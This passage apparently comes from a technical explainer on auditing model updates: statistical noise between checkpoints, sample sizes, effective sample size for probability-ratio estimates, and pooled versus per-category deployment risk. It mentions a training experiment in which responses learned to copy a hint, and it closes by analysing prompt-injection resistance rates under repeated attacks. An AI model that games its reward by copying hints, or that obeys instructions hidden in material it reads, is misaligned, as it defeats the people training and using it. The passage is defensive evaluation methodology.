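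To separate noise from real changes, the auditor can evaluate the old model twice and plot those differences as well. Only the extra spread between the old and new models, beyond the spread between the old model's two evaluations, is evidence of change. With 32 responses per problem, Chakma and colleagues found that evaluating one model twice produced about 81% of the disagreement they saw between separately trained models.

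It is also a mistake to pick the prompts with the largest drops and report those drops, because their size is partly due to chance. A safer method is to use half of each prompt's responses to find suspicious prompts and the other half to estimate how much those prompts changed. Grouping prompts in advance by subject or context requires fewer responses per prompt, but it only finds losses concentrated in particular groups.

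### Checkpoints and what they cost

Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits alongside the reward throughout training. In the hint experiment, a penalty for copying would have come too late once every response copied the hint.

Their own measurements took many more responses than training did. For each of the 20 updates in the feature experiments with frozen lower layers, they sampled 512 responses for the Price equation and two more sets of 512 to measure the change directly. This came to 30,720 responses per run, six times the 5,120 used for training. In the hint experiment, measurement took about 248,000 responses per run, compared with 12,800 for training.

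An ordinary audit can use far fewer responses. For a trait of the text, such as hedging or copying a hint, the selection term accounts for the whole change, so the auditor only needs to measure the trait's level at each checkpoint. In the feature experiment, 512 responses at each of the 21 checkpoints would have totaled 10,752. The number needed does not grow with the size of the training batch, and a long run does not need a measurement after every update.

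The right sample size depends on how common the trait is. If about half the responses from each of two checkpoints show the trait, sampling 512 responses per checkpoint gives the difference in rates a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 responses from each checkpoint.

Estimates that use probability ratios need more care. In the simulation with 512 prompts, Soubki and colleagues estimated the total change in the trait to within 0.0052 of the true value when they used at least 64 samples per update. With fewer samples, the error reached 0.0244.

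For language models, the main danger is a large gap between checkpoints, which let a few responses with very high ratios $\omega$ dominate the first estimates for feature 27505. The effective sample size measures this problem:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all ratios are the same. In the feature experiment with frozen lower layers, 512 responses had an effective size of 369 to 485 for neighbouring checkpoints. In the version with every layer trained, the effective size was 6 to 12 across the first three updates.

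With as few as 6 to 12 effective samples, even the sign of the estimated selection term can be wrong. In one run, the term for control feature 22996 was +0.009 when estimated from the ratios but −0.042 when estimated from fresh samples, with a 95% interval from −0.065 to −0.018. The ratios should average one, so their average of 0.26 in that run was a simple warning sign. An auditor who sees an average that far from one should sample new responses from the later checkpoint or compare checkpoints that are closer together.

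### Deployment risk as a pooled quantity

One might object that users face the pooled risk. The expected number of unsafe responses in a day is the sum, over all kinds of request, of the number of requests times the unsafe rate for that kind. If traffic shifted toward harder requests, a figure adjusted to last year's mix would miss the added risk.

The objection is correct about expected harm. If real traffic matches the even mix in the earlier example, unsafe responses have risen from 12% to 19% of the total, and the developer should act on that. But the pooled figures do not show which change would help. A developer who blamed the new model and restored the old one would raise the unsafe share to 22.5%. The table of both models on both mixes shows this, and it suggests adding safeguards for hard requests instead.

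The pooled score on a test set is often a poor estimate of deployment risk. OpenAI's test prompts, for example, are deliberately difficult, and it tests for safe responses without the additional safeguards that protect the deployed product. A better estimate would measure each category's unsafe rate with the safeguards on, weight it by the category's share of real traffic, and count severe harms more heavily.

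| Question | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the update make the model safer? | Average change on fixed prompts with fixed weights |
| How many unsafe responses will users receive? | Unsafe rates weighted by current traffic, with safeguards on |
| Did any kind of request get worse? | Changes by category and the distribution over prompts |
| Do wrong answers make up more of what the grader accepts on a typical prompt? | Wrong share on each prompt, averaged over prompts |

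Even an average weighted by real traffic is a poor measure of how well a model resists attackers, who choose their prompts and can try repeatedly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The 0.21% failure rate could mean that every attack scenario has the same small chance of success, in which case only 12% of scenarios would withstand 1,000 independent attempts. Or the failures could all come from 1% of scenarios, in which an attack succeeds 21% of the time, while the other 99% would withstand any number of attempts. The average is the same in both cases, so a developer needs the rate for each scenario to know whether to fix a few specific weaknesses or limit how often anyone can try.
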